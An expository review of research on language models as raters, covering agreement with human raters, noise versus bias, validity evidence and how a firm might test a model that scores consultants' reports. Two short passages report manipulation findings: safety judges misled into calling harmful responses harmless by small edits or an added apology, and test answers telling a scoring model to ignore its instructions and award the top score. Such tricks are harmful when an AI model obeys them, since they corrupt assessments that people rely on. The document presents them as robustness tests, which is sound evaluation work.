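When human ratings are the standard, researchers can compare agreement among models, agreement among people, and agreement between models and people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated each answer. The table gives average correlations between individual raters, so no correlation is raised by averaging several raters' scores first.

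| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (unsupported content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the models' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level. Someone who saw only the correlations between models could not have detected this gap. On task quality, which depends on whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can check, the models' agreement with people was 88% of the human level.

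Mukherjee and colleagues also express these results as angles. They subtract a rater's average score from each of that rater's scores and treat the resulting list of numbers as an arrow. Two raters' arrows point the same way if the raters order and space the answers identically, and are at right angles if their scores are uncorrelated. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.50 corresponds to 60°. For a single criterion, the angle adds no information to the correlation.

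A leave-one-out comparison measured how far one person's ratings, and each model's, were from the average of the other two people's ratings. The models were further from that average than the person was, by a mean of 11.0° on linguistic acceptability, 9.3° on hallucinations and 4.3° on task quality. Averaging all five models' ratings brought them closer, but not as close as one person's on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations.

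From the results for panels of one to five, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these models, however large, would match one person on those two criteria. They assume that each additional model brings about 60% of the improvement that the previous one brought. The averaging formula implies that improvements shrink more slowly than that. One can instead estimate how an unlimited panel would do by correcting for error on both sides:

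correlation between the models' shared view and people's = model–person correlation / √(model–model correlation × person–person correlation)

| Criterion | One model | Unlimited panel of such models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Hallucinations | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Task quality | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Each figure estimates the correlation with people's true scores, assuming that the models' errors are unrelated to those of any one person. On linguistic acceptability, a panel of unlimited size would do about as well as a single person. On hallucinations, about eight models would match one person. A panel is therefore worth more than Mukherjee and colleagues suggest, but the models' consensus still differs noticeably from people's, and adding similar models would not change that.

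The results may not carry over to English or to newer models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models might have been poor at rating how natural an answer sounded because they were weak in some of the languages. The gap between model–model and model–human agreement varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The contrast between subjective and checkable criteria is also based on only one checkable criterion. Whether an answer contains unsupported content is arguably a factual question too, though harder to check.

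### Panels in medicine and law

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice when a patient's message leaves out something important. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A reply was acceptable if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. The same four models then judged the replies, and two independent clinicians rated 50 of them.

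| Rater | Replies rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four models were more permissive than the stricter clinician, and averaging their verdicts would not remove leniency they share. However, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other clinician. The two clinicians' kappa was 0.47, so it is unclear whether the models were too lenient or one clinician was too strict. The 50 replies also came from only 33 conversations, and the deletion left some of those questions answerable.

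The stricter clinician accepted replies more often when all four models had approved them, but both clinicians still rejected some of these replies. All four models approved 31 of the 50 replies. The stricter clinician accepted 74% of those 31, compared with 52% of all 50, and the more lenient clinician accepted 84% of the 31.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models rated how comprehensive each step of the analysis was. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09, but each model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute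 for people.

The students' low agreement makes that conclusion premature. If one student's ratings have a reliability of roughly 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of 0.23, and the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with that average is √0.23, or 0.48. The models' correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the average then imply correlations of about 0.33 to 0.69 with the students' true scores, compared with √0.09, or 0.30, for a single student. By this rough estimate, every model was at least as close to the students' shared view as a single student was.

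The students' alpha was low partly because most of their ratings were 4s and 5s. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The models weren't consistently reliable either. When they rated how concise the analyses were, their alpha was 0.08, about the same as the students' 0.11. But both groups ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order on average, so they could agree about broad differences while disagreeing about individual answers.

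A panel of models may also miss a disagreement that would appear among human raters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked answers to the Thai bar exam. On a few contested answers, one examiner gave scores of 1 or 2 and the other two gave scores from 6 to 8. Of the 26 models that marked the same answers, 22 agreed with the two more generous examiners, and none consistently agreed with the third. The 22 models may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence of that if they all learned the same reading of the law.

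### Clear criteria

Models and people can agree closely when the criteria are clear. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, used written definitions to classify each response as refusing or complying. Three people classified a sample of 1,000 responses.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
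|---|---|
| The two models | 0.942 |
| Pairs of people | 0.852 to 0.894 |
| GPT-5.5 and the human consensus | 0.857 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the human consensus | 0.868 |
| Individual models and individual people | 0.804 to 0.922 |

The last row is the like-for-like comparison with pairs of people and shows roughly human-level agreement. Similarly, the judge that Huang and colleagues used for scientific formulas had kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 with individual experts, while the experts had kappas of 0.62 to 0.91 with each other.

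Even in *SciIntBench*, the models agreed more with each other than with people. This may partly reflect the different samples, since the models' kappa covers 20,548 responses, but a few shared errors could also produce it. A second model that almost always gives the same verdict as the first adds little information, so agreement with people is the better reason to trust either model.

Models can agree with one another more than people do and still give ratings close to people's. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 among three models and 0.69 among three people. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, depending on how widely used the languages were. Correcting for error in the human average raises a correlation of 0.78 to about 0.84, close to the 0.83 expected of one person. The models' average rating was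 therefore about as accurate as a single person's, despite the models' higher alpha.

### When a panel's agreement counts as evidence

Agreement among models is evidence to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if they had been wrong. This is often true of problems with definite answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer to only six of 198 science problems. Two of the six were not real shared errors, and the other four came from conventions or assumptions the models had in common.

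Kohli's results show that agreement among models is still evidence when their errors are correlated, but weaker evidence. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when they did not. A firm could therefore use disagreement between models to decide which reports a manager should read. Skipping the reports on which the models agree would be less safe, because about 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

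A panel is most useful against errors that only one model makes. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the three other judges rated 30% of them overconfident on average. Part of that gap is due to GPT-5.5's general leniency, but a firm that relied on GPT-5.5 alone would have ranked it second of the four models instead of third.

Choosing models whose errors differ may help more than adding models, but independence alone is not enough. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with an effective number of just 1.4, because the models' individual accuracy outweighed their lack of independence.

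Measuring whether agreement among models adds evidence requires some items with trusted answers or human ratings, and Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set before relying on a panel. The result applies only to similar judgements. If a panel matches people on whether a response is a refusal, its agreement about another possible refusal deserves some weight, but that record gives no reason to trust its agreement that a consultant's report is well argued.

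## When a more consistent rater is also more accurate

Random error always makes ratings less accurate, so a rater who makes less of it has an advantage, although consistency does not prove that ratings are valid. Random error weakens the correlation between ratings and any outcome, just as it weakens their correlation with a model's scores.

Suppose supervisors' true scores correlate at 0.60 with the repeat business each consultant brings in. With a reliability of 0.52, one supervisor's ratings would correlate with repeat business at 0.60 × √0.52, or 0.43. Raising reliability to 0.95 would increase the correlation to 0.60 × √0.95, or 0.58, and the share of variance in repeat business that the ratings explain from 19% to 34%.

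This calculation holds only if the true scores stay the same. Averaging 18 supervisors' ratings meets that condition, because it only reduces the error. Replacing the supervisors with a model may not, because the stable part of the model's scores may reflect something else, such as how confident the prose is. If that stable part correlates at only 0.40 with repeat business, the model's ratings correlate at 0.39, and a single supervisor's ratings are a better guide. The model and a single supervisor predict repeat business equally well when the stable part correlates at about 0.44. A very consistent model can therefore be a better guide than a single supervisor even if the stable part of its scores tracks repeat business somewhat less well than the supervisors' shared view does.

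### Bias and noise

The best-known case for consistency is a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), *Noise*. They define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", and split error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Vasant Dhar, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the example of two offenders who both deserve five years in prison but get three and seven. The bias is zero, the noise is two years and the mean squared error is 4. A rule that gave both offenders six years would be wrong in both cases, but its mean squared error would be 1. A rule that gave them both eight years would be just as consistent, but its mean squared error would be 9.

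The book divides noise much as generalizability theory divides error, into differences in how severe raters are, differences in how they respond to particular cases, and variation in the same rater's judgments between occasions. A firm could remove the first two by having one supervisor rate everyone. Rankings would improve a little because every employee would face the same severity, but the supervisor's mistaken views of particular employees would remain and would now count as bias instead of noise. Replacing forty managers with one model has the same effect, so the drop in noise is not evidence that the model rates well.

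*Signal failure*, a critical review in Prospect, asks what the "signal" is if all variation in judgement counts as noise. The reviewer takes the book's answer to be that people who disagree can't all be right. That answer is convincing for judges who sentence identical offenders, but less so for two supervisors who have watched different parts of an employee's job.

Dhar is more favourable to machines than the book and complains that it does not explain when machines should replace people. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has affected their inputs or the outcome they predict. Such an algorithm would have no noise but a stable bias.

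### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copied

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the value of consistency by reanalysing the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from those scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. The formula copied the clinician's usual way of weighting the scores and applied it identically to every patient.

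Of the 29 formulas, 25 matched the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians. But the average correlation with the diagnosis rose only from 0.28 for the clinicians to 0.31 for the formulas. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings gave 0.35, so combining many raters helped more than making one rater consistent.

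Goldberg's figures also show that some of the clinicians' inconsistency was informative. A typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.77 with the formula that copied them, and the formula correlated at 0.31 with the diagnosis. If the clinician had departed from the formula only at random, the ratings would have correlated with the diagnosis at about 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.28, so some of the departures reflected something real about the patients that the formula missed. The formulas were still more accurate than the clinicians because the departures contained more noise than useful information.

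Like Goldberg, Robyn Dawes had explained such results by arguing that a formula keeps an expert's sound principles and drops the effects of fatigue and boredom. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong". Dawes had generated 10,000 formulas for each of several datasets, with weights that were random except that each score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's data, the random formulas correlated with the diagnosis at 0.30 on average, almost the same as the formulas copied from clinicians.

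The random formulas did better than the copied ones in three of four other comparisons. In one, students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of first-year graduate students in psychology. The correlation with the actual grades was 0.33 for the students' predictions, 0.50 for formulas that copied those predictions, 0.51 for random formulas, and 0.60 for a formula that weighted every score equally.

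The experts' weights therefore added little. The formulas worked because they counted each score in the right direction and because researchers had given them scores related to the outcome. Goldberg also quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a formula that copies judges will repeat any misconception they share about a piece of information.

### Combining information about job candidates

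*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement. Both had information such as test scores, interviews and work simulations, and the experts sometimes had more of it. The formulas' predictions correlated with job performance at 0.44, and the experts' at 0.28. The gap was smaller for promotion (0.42 and 0.36) and disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for overfitting.

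Many of these formulas had weights fitted to known outcomes, so they were based on better information than the experts had, as well as being more consistent. But in five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula added or averaged the scores with equal weights. A plain average over those five gives 0.33 for the formulas and 0.23 for the experts, so the formulas had an advantage even without fitted weights.

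Formulas do not always have a large advantage over clinicians. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better than clinicians in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, isolated the effect of consistency. They used data from two companies, where psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, using random positive weights. One simulation used the same weights for every candidate, and the other drew new weights for each candidate.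 They repeated both simulations 10,000 times. The table gives correlations with supervisors' later ratings of performance.

| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist's overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
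| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two sets of random weights were equally uninformed, so consistency alone roughly doubled the correlation. The consistent random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of simulations for Company A and in all of them for Company B.

These results carry over only partly to language models. In Yu and Kuncel's data, people had already rated how well each candidate led and communicated, and the formula only had to add up their ratings. A model that scores a consultant's report has to rate the report's qualities as well as combine the ratings. Goldberg, Dawes and Kuncel's teams could also check the formulas against diagnoses, grades or performance ratings. A firm that knows only that its model is consistent has nothing comparable to check the model's scores against.

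### GPT-5-mini as a rater of performance

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave GPT-5-mini three rating tasks, each with more objective information than the last.

In the first, the model rated how well the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had performed in 2024. The prompt gave only the executive's name and company. The model gave about 60% of the executives the middle rating on a scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", and hardly ever used the two lowest ratings. Companies' appraisals of their employees typically show the same pattern.

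Rilke and Sliwka then asked the model to place each executive in a fifth of the group, from the best 20% to the worst 20%. About 100 executives belong in the bottom fifth by definition, but the model put only one there (0.2%) when it rated executives singly and four (0.8%) when it rated them in groups of five. The single ratings averaged 3.57, whereas correct placements would average 3.

Bunching scores near the middle is not always a mistake, because a rater with little information has good reason to do it. But a lack of information can't justify rating most of a group above its own average. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from human writing about business leaders, which tends to be positive, but they did not test that explanation.

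The second task had an approximate standard for accuracy, the quality level each application was written to match. GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs, with each application assigned one of five quality levels at random. A separate run of the model then rated them without knowing the level. On the general scale, it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3 instead of a 1. Rating applications in groups of five reduced the average error from 0.75 points to 0.51. Giving every application a 3 would have produced an average error of 1.2 points.

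When the model sorted applications into fifths, five at a time, it put close to 20% in each fifth. However, these ratings were off by 0.53 points on average, no better than the ratings on the general scale. A realistic spread of scores therefore doesn't show that each application got the right score.

This task shows less about real applicants than it seems to, because the same model wrote and rated the applications. In one weak application, the applicant says they have used Excel "a bit", while a strong one lists a top-10% degree, five software tools and measured results. The model could identify applications that met its own criteria, but an employer might use different criteria.

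### When the model came close to the best possible estimate

The third task used an earlier experiment by David Kusterer and Dirk Sliwka, in which people recruited online played workers and supervisors. Each worker typed the text from 100 hard-to-read images over ten pages. A supervisor saw the worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5% correct) and how widely their results varied. The supervisor estimated the worker's percentage correct across all ten pages. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information about 260 workers.

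One page is a small sample, and some pages had tighter time limits than others. The best estimate therefore lies between the worker's result on that page and the average for all workers. This is called a Bayesian estimate because it combines new evidence with what was known beforehand. The model's ratings closely followed the line

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page result

This is almost exactly a weighted average, with 52.5% of the weight on the worker's score on the page and 47.5% on the overall average of 42.5. A worker who typed three of the ten images correctly would get a rating of about 36. The line accounted for 99% of the variance in the model's ratings, and it was very close to the best line Rilke and Sliwka could fit to the workers' true results.

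They measured error as the distance between a rating and the worker's true percentage, and adjusted for how misleading the page was. The model's error was 8.87 points smaller than the supervisors'. In another version, where the supervisors knew their rating would set the worker's bonus, the model's error was 12.59 points smaller. The table shows the errors their regressions imply when the page matches the worker's true percentage.

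| | Supervisors | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rating does not affect pay | 12.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Rating sets a bonus | 17.2 points | 4.6 points |

The first row clearly shows the benefit of removing noise. When pay was not at stake, the supervisors were hardly biased as a group. For a page result of 42.5%, their average rating was about 42.6, and they gave the page roughly the right weight. But individual supervisors gave very different ratings after seeing the same result. Averaging several supervisors' ratings would have removed much of their error, so the model was more accurate mostly because it applied a sensible rule every time.

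In the second row, the supervisors' ratings are biased as well as noisy. They were about 10 points higher when a bonus depended on them, while the model's ratings did not change. Rilke and Sliwka report that the model's advantage was significantly larger with a bonus, but the 3.7-point increase narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level.

### What the model needed

The three tasks suggest that a model's consistency improves accuracy when the prompt contains objective information about the quality being rated. Without that information, the model's ratings show the same leniency and bunching as human ratings. But objective information alone was not enough. When the model rated the same typists from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", it gave 56.5% of them the middle rating, because a page result does not show what the employer expects. When it placed them in fifths, the bunching and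 leniency disappeared, even though it rated each typist separately.

The evidence for this condition is still limited. Rilke and Sliwka tested one small model, and only in the typing task did they compare it with people who had the same information. The tasks also differed in ways other than objectivity. The prompt about chief executives contained no facts about their performance, so the model might have rated them more accurately if it had seen their companies' results.

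The typing task did not require a language model either. An employer who knows the average and how reliable one page is can calculate the same ratings in a spreadsheet. A language model would be more useful where the objective evidence is in a document that someone has to read, but none of the three tasks tested that with real documents.

Some questions about a consultant's report can be checked against facts, such as whether its figures match their sources or whether last year's forecasts came true. If a firm gave the model the sources, the actual results and the usual error rate in its reports, the model would have roughly the same kind of information it had in the typing task. The firm has no such facts to supply on whether the report argues well, so the typing result gives it little reason to expect the model to judge that more accurately than its managers do.

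## What would show that a model's ratings are valid

There is no answer key for whether a consultant's report argues well, so a firm testing a model's scores for argument quality will probably compare them with its managers' scores. Most researchers also compare a model's scores with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted language models as judges before checking what the models' scores measure.

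### Why agreement with people is not enough

A new measure gains support if it correlates with an established measure of the same quality. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The correlation supports the new measure only if the established one is valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings of generated text are valid. They cite a review of twenty years of such ratings, which found vague instructions and criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all.

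Their main example is SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries. Its human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later teams tested models against those ratings. One wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and had the model choose between two summaries or score them from 1 to 10. The third kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The models therefore had somewhat different tasks from the human raters, which makes the correlations between their ratings hard to interpret.

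Disagreement among people also weakens the comparison, because it limits how closely a model can agree with them. Neither problem shows that models judge badly. If the human ratings are invalid, a low correlation with them is weak evidence against a model, just as a high one is weak evidence for it. A firm needs evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of its managers' ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues list seven aspects of validity, including whether scores cover all of the quality being measured and whether they predict related outcomes. They find that studies of model judges have concentrated on consistency, agreement with people and whether the results look plausible.

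### Later outcomes

If a score measures quality, it should predict the results of good work, such as accurate forecasts or clients who benefit from the advice. This evidence doesn't depend on any rater's opinion, but outcomes also have many causes besides the quality of the work.

If the quality of a report accounts for 10% of the variance in how much the client gains, even a perfect rating of quality would correlate with the gain at only √0.10, or 0.32. In the earlier example, one manager's ratings correlated with quality at 0.72 and the model's at 0.50, so their correlations with clients' gains would be 0.23 and 0.16. At the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 150 reports for an 80% chance of showing that the manager's ratings predict gains at all. It would need nearly 2,000 for the same chance of showing that they predict gains better than the model's do.

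Outcomes can also make a model's ratings look more valid than they are. If partners see the scores and give the best clients to the highest-rated consultants, those consultants will bring in more business even if the model rated them at random. The firm can prevent this by hiding the scores until the outcomes are known.

### Planted flaws and irrelevant changes

A firm can also test the model on reports that it has deliberately made worse. For example, it might copy 50 finished reports, multiply the market estimate in each copy by ten, and check whether the model gives the copies lower scores. This test needs no human ratings because the firm knows which version is worse. It misleads if the planted flaws are cruder than real ones, and it can't show whether the model misses flaws that nobody thought to plant. If the same model plants the flaws and rates the reports, the flaws may be ones it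 detects easily, as with the applications that GPT-5-mini both wrote and rated.

The opposite test changes something that should not affect the score, such as a report's length, its position in a pair or the author's name. Chehbouni and colleagues describe two studies of safety judges, which are models that decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. In one, small changes to the responses led judges to classify up to 100% of the harmful ones as harmless. In the other, adding an apology could have the same effect.

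A model needs to pass two kinds of test. Its ratings should stay the same after an irrelevant change to a report, and they should drop after a flaw is planted in it. A rater that gave every report a 3 would pass only the first, and one that marked down every altered report would pass only the second. Some changes are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant, such as rewriting a report in plainer prose, which may improve it.

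The firm can test for bias against a group of writers by putting different names on the same report and comparing the model's scores. Comparing the groups' average scores is weaker evidence, because their work may differ in quality. Comparing the gap between model and human scores across groups accounts for that difference, but misses any bias that the human raters share with the model. ETS advises choosing groups that matter for the particular use, such as countries or test centres. A consulting firm might compare consultants who write in their first language with those who don't.

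Authors may also try to trick the model. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, recommend testing the model with answers that are off-topic, copy the question, or tell the model to ignore its instructions and award the top score. When they tried the last trick, it worked on some models but not others.

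### Related and unrelated measures

A model's ratings should correlate with other measures of the same quality, preferably ones that aren't ratings, and correlate less with measures of different qualities. Researchers call the second requirement discriminant validity. Chehbouni and colleagues say models often fall short of it by confusing criteria such as fluency and relevance.

Suppose a model's ratings of argument correlate at 0.45 with a partner's ratings of argument and at 0.70 with the model's own ratings of style. Both of the model's ratings may reflect one general impression. But people who write well may also argue well, so the firm needs to know how strongly the two qualities are related. It can estimate this by having one manager rate only argument and another rate only style, so that no single manager's general impression raises the correlation.

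### A discussed consensus

Several experts can rate a report independently, write down their reasons, and then agree on a score. Discussion can correct an error that averaging would preserve. In the earlier example, only one manager in forty noticed that the market estimate was wrong, and that manager's rating would lower the average only from 4.5 to 4.4. If that manager showed the others the appendix, they might all lower their scores.

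A consensus among experts can also reflect the most senior person's opinion, or a mistake they all make. The experts should agree on their scores before seeing the model's, since the model's scores might otherwise influence theirs.

Casabianca and colleagues also want experts to compare the model's stated reasons with their own. This can reveal when the model gave a good score for a bad reason, but a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the model judged sensibly. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that studies of these explanations have tested whether they are coherent or stable, not whether they reflect how the model reached its score.

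### Effects on the people rated

A model's ratings may be good at first but get worse once people know what earns a high rating. Consultants could learn to write the confident prose that the model rates highly, or draft their reports with a related model. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models are biased towards text from their own model family, and that the bias grows when the model that helped write the text is closely related to the one rating it.

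To check whether consultants are learning to write for the model, managers can keep rating a random sample of reports without seeing the model's scores. If the model's average rises from 3.4 to 4.0 over a year while the managers' stays at 3.4, the consultants have probably learned what raises the model's ratings. Alternatively, the reports may have improved while the managers raised their standards. Adding undated reports from the previous year to the sample would help tell these explanations apart.

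Casabianca and colleagues also suggest surveying people about morale and anxiety, and comparing the effects of model and human scoring, since any new appraisal may cause anxiety. Chehbouni and colleagues consider wider effects, including lost work for paid raters and the energy that models use. These effects matter when a firm decides whether to use a model, but they don't show whether the model's scores measure quality.

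### When several ratings are defensible

If four managers rate a report 2, 2, 5 and 5, the average of 3.5 matches none of their opinions. Keeping all four ratings preserves the split and lets the firm check whether the model's scores are distributed like the managers'. Chehbouni and colleagues consider this especially important for contested judgements, such as what counts as hate speech, where disagreement can be informative.

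Even the full set of ratings can leave out some of what raters think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that raters usually have to choose one answer even if they find several reasonable. Suppose ten managers mark a report as acceptable or not acceptable and split five to five. Five may be sure it is acceptable and five sure it isn't, or all ten may find both answers defensible and pick one arbitrarily. If they could tick every defensible answer, "acceptable" would get five ticks in the first case and ten in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of single choices can distinguish such cases, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

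Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The models answered each item repeatedly, sometimes choosing one answer and sometimes ticking all the reasonable ones. The human data contained only single choices, so the researchers simulated the missing ticks, varying the probability that a person who had chosen a negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They then picked the model that agreed best with people's single choices and measured how well it filtered content and how well it estimated how common a property was.

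The model picked this way performed up to 31% worse than the one picked by comparing ticks. In an earlier version of the analysis with eight models, the usual method ranked Mistral Small second to last at judging toxicity, although its filtering decisions were the closest to the simulated human ones. This happens because raters differ in how they choose when two answers seem reasonable. When models rated the fluency of summaries, the estimated probability that a model that chose the negative answer had also accepted the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

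The 31% loss is the largest, and on some tasks both methods picked the same model. The researchers also defined success by the ticks, which favoured the method that used them. Nobody knows how closely real people's ticks would match the simulated ones, but the proof about single choices doesn't depend on this.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend either telling raters how to handle ambiguous cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option, or asking them for every rating they consider reasonable. In their simulation, collecting both a single rating and all reasonable ratings for just 100 items gave most of the benefit of collecting all reasonable ratings for every item. A manager could therefore answer "3 or 4" on a sample of reports, and the firm would not count a model's 4 as an error.

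### Scoring aspiring school principals

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, tested models on judgements close to those an employer makes, using answers from 200 educators in Tennessee who hoped to become school principals. For one written question, the educators had to choose between a strict teacher with excellent results and a popular teacher with weaker ones. In an interview, they explained how they would fill vacancies. Trained people and six models scored the answers with the same rubrics, and the researchers averaged each model's scores over ten runs.

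The table gives ICCs for 141 written answers. Rubin and Grissom compare each model with the average human score, which contains less error than one person's score. The last column therefore estimates the ICC that a rater as accurate as one person would achieve against that average, assuming two people scored each answer and made independent errors.

| What the rubric measured | Between people | Best model and the human average | Expected of one person |
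|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of reasoning | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Which teacher the person preferred | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Hiring priorities mentioned | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The best models did better than one person at identifying preferences and priorities, but worse at judging reasoning, the criterion closest to how well a report argues. Part of that shortfall comes from the models' leniency, which counts as error in this ICC. People rated reasoning 2.88 out of 5 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.38.

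On hiring priorities, 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt reached the 0.56 found between people, but only four exceeded the fairer standard of 0.63.

Rubin and Grissom found no significant differences by race or sex in the models' scores beyond any in the human scores. About 87% of the participants were white, so the written test probably included fewer than 20 non-white people, and the researchers could have missed a moderate bias. They acknowledge that the models may reproduce biases in the human scores.

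Their advice on sample size is too optimistic. They conclude that people need to score only 6% to 15% of the written answers to estimate a model's ICC to within 10%. But they averaged the results of 50 random samples of each size, which hides how much the samples differ. A school district would draw only one sample. If it scored 21 answers (15%) and found a correlation of 0.71, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.87.

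The study examined whether models could replace human scorers, and Rubin and Grissom say that it did not test whether the scores were valid. To test validity, researchers could track whether the educators with high scores go on to hire better teachers.

### What testing specialists ask for

Casabianca and colleagues ask for more evidence for generative models than for older scoring programs. Developers of an older program could choose features such as grammar and organisation, link them to the rubric and inspect their weights. Nobody can trace a language model's score this way. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want developers to justify their choice of model, document the prompt, rescore the same answers over time, and have experts review scores at every level. They also ask for correlations with other tests and outcomes, and for checks on fairness and consequences.

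They tried this approach on GPT-4, which scored 1,581 answers from three standardised tests. Its weighted kappa with human ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.76, compared with 0.60 to 0.88 for e-rater, ETS's older program. They judged the evidence too weak to justify using GPT-4 alone for tests with serious consequences, because they had no correlations with the multiple-choice sections, no expert review of the scores, and too little evidence on fairness or repeatability. Newer models might agree more closely with people, but that would not fill these gaps.

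### Four combinations of agreement

The result of comparing a model with people depends on how much the people agree with each other and how closely the model agrees with them. In the table, "near" and "well below" describe how the model's agreement with one person compares with a second person's agreement with that same person.

| Agreement between people | Model's agreement with people | What the firm may conclude | What to examine next |
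|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near the human level | The model can probably stand in for one of these raters on similar work | Errors that people and model share, using planted flaws and outcomes |
| High | Well below it | Unreliable human ratings do not explain the gap | The reports with the largest gaps, and whether the people rely on a shortcut |
| Low | Near the human level | The model predicts a person's rating about as well as another person does | Why people disagree, and which ratings predict outcomes |
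| Low | Well below it | The model misses much of what little the people agree on | More human ratings, then whether the model detects something they miss |

The firm has its best case for using the model when people agree and the model matches them, as in *SciIntBench*'s test of whether responses refused to help with misconduct. The firm still needs evidence from outside the ratings, because agreement doesn't show that the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a model that counted pages would match the two page-counting clerks perfectly.

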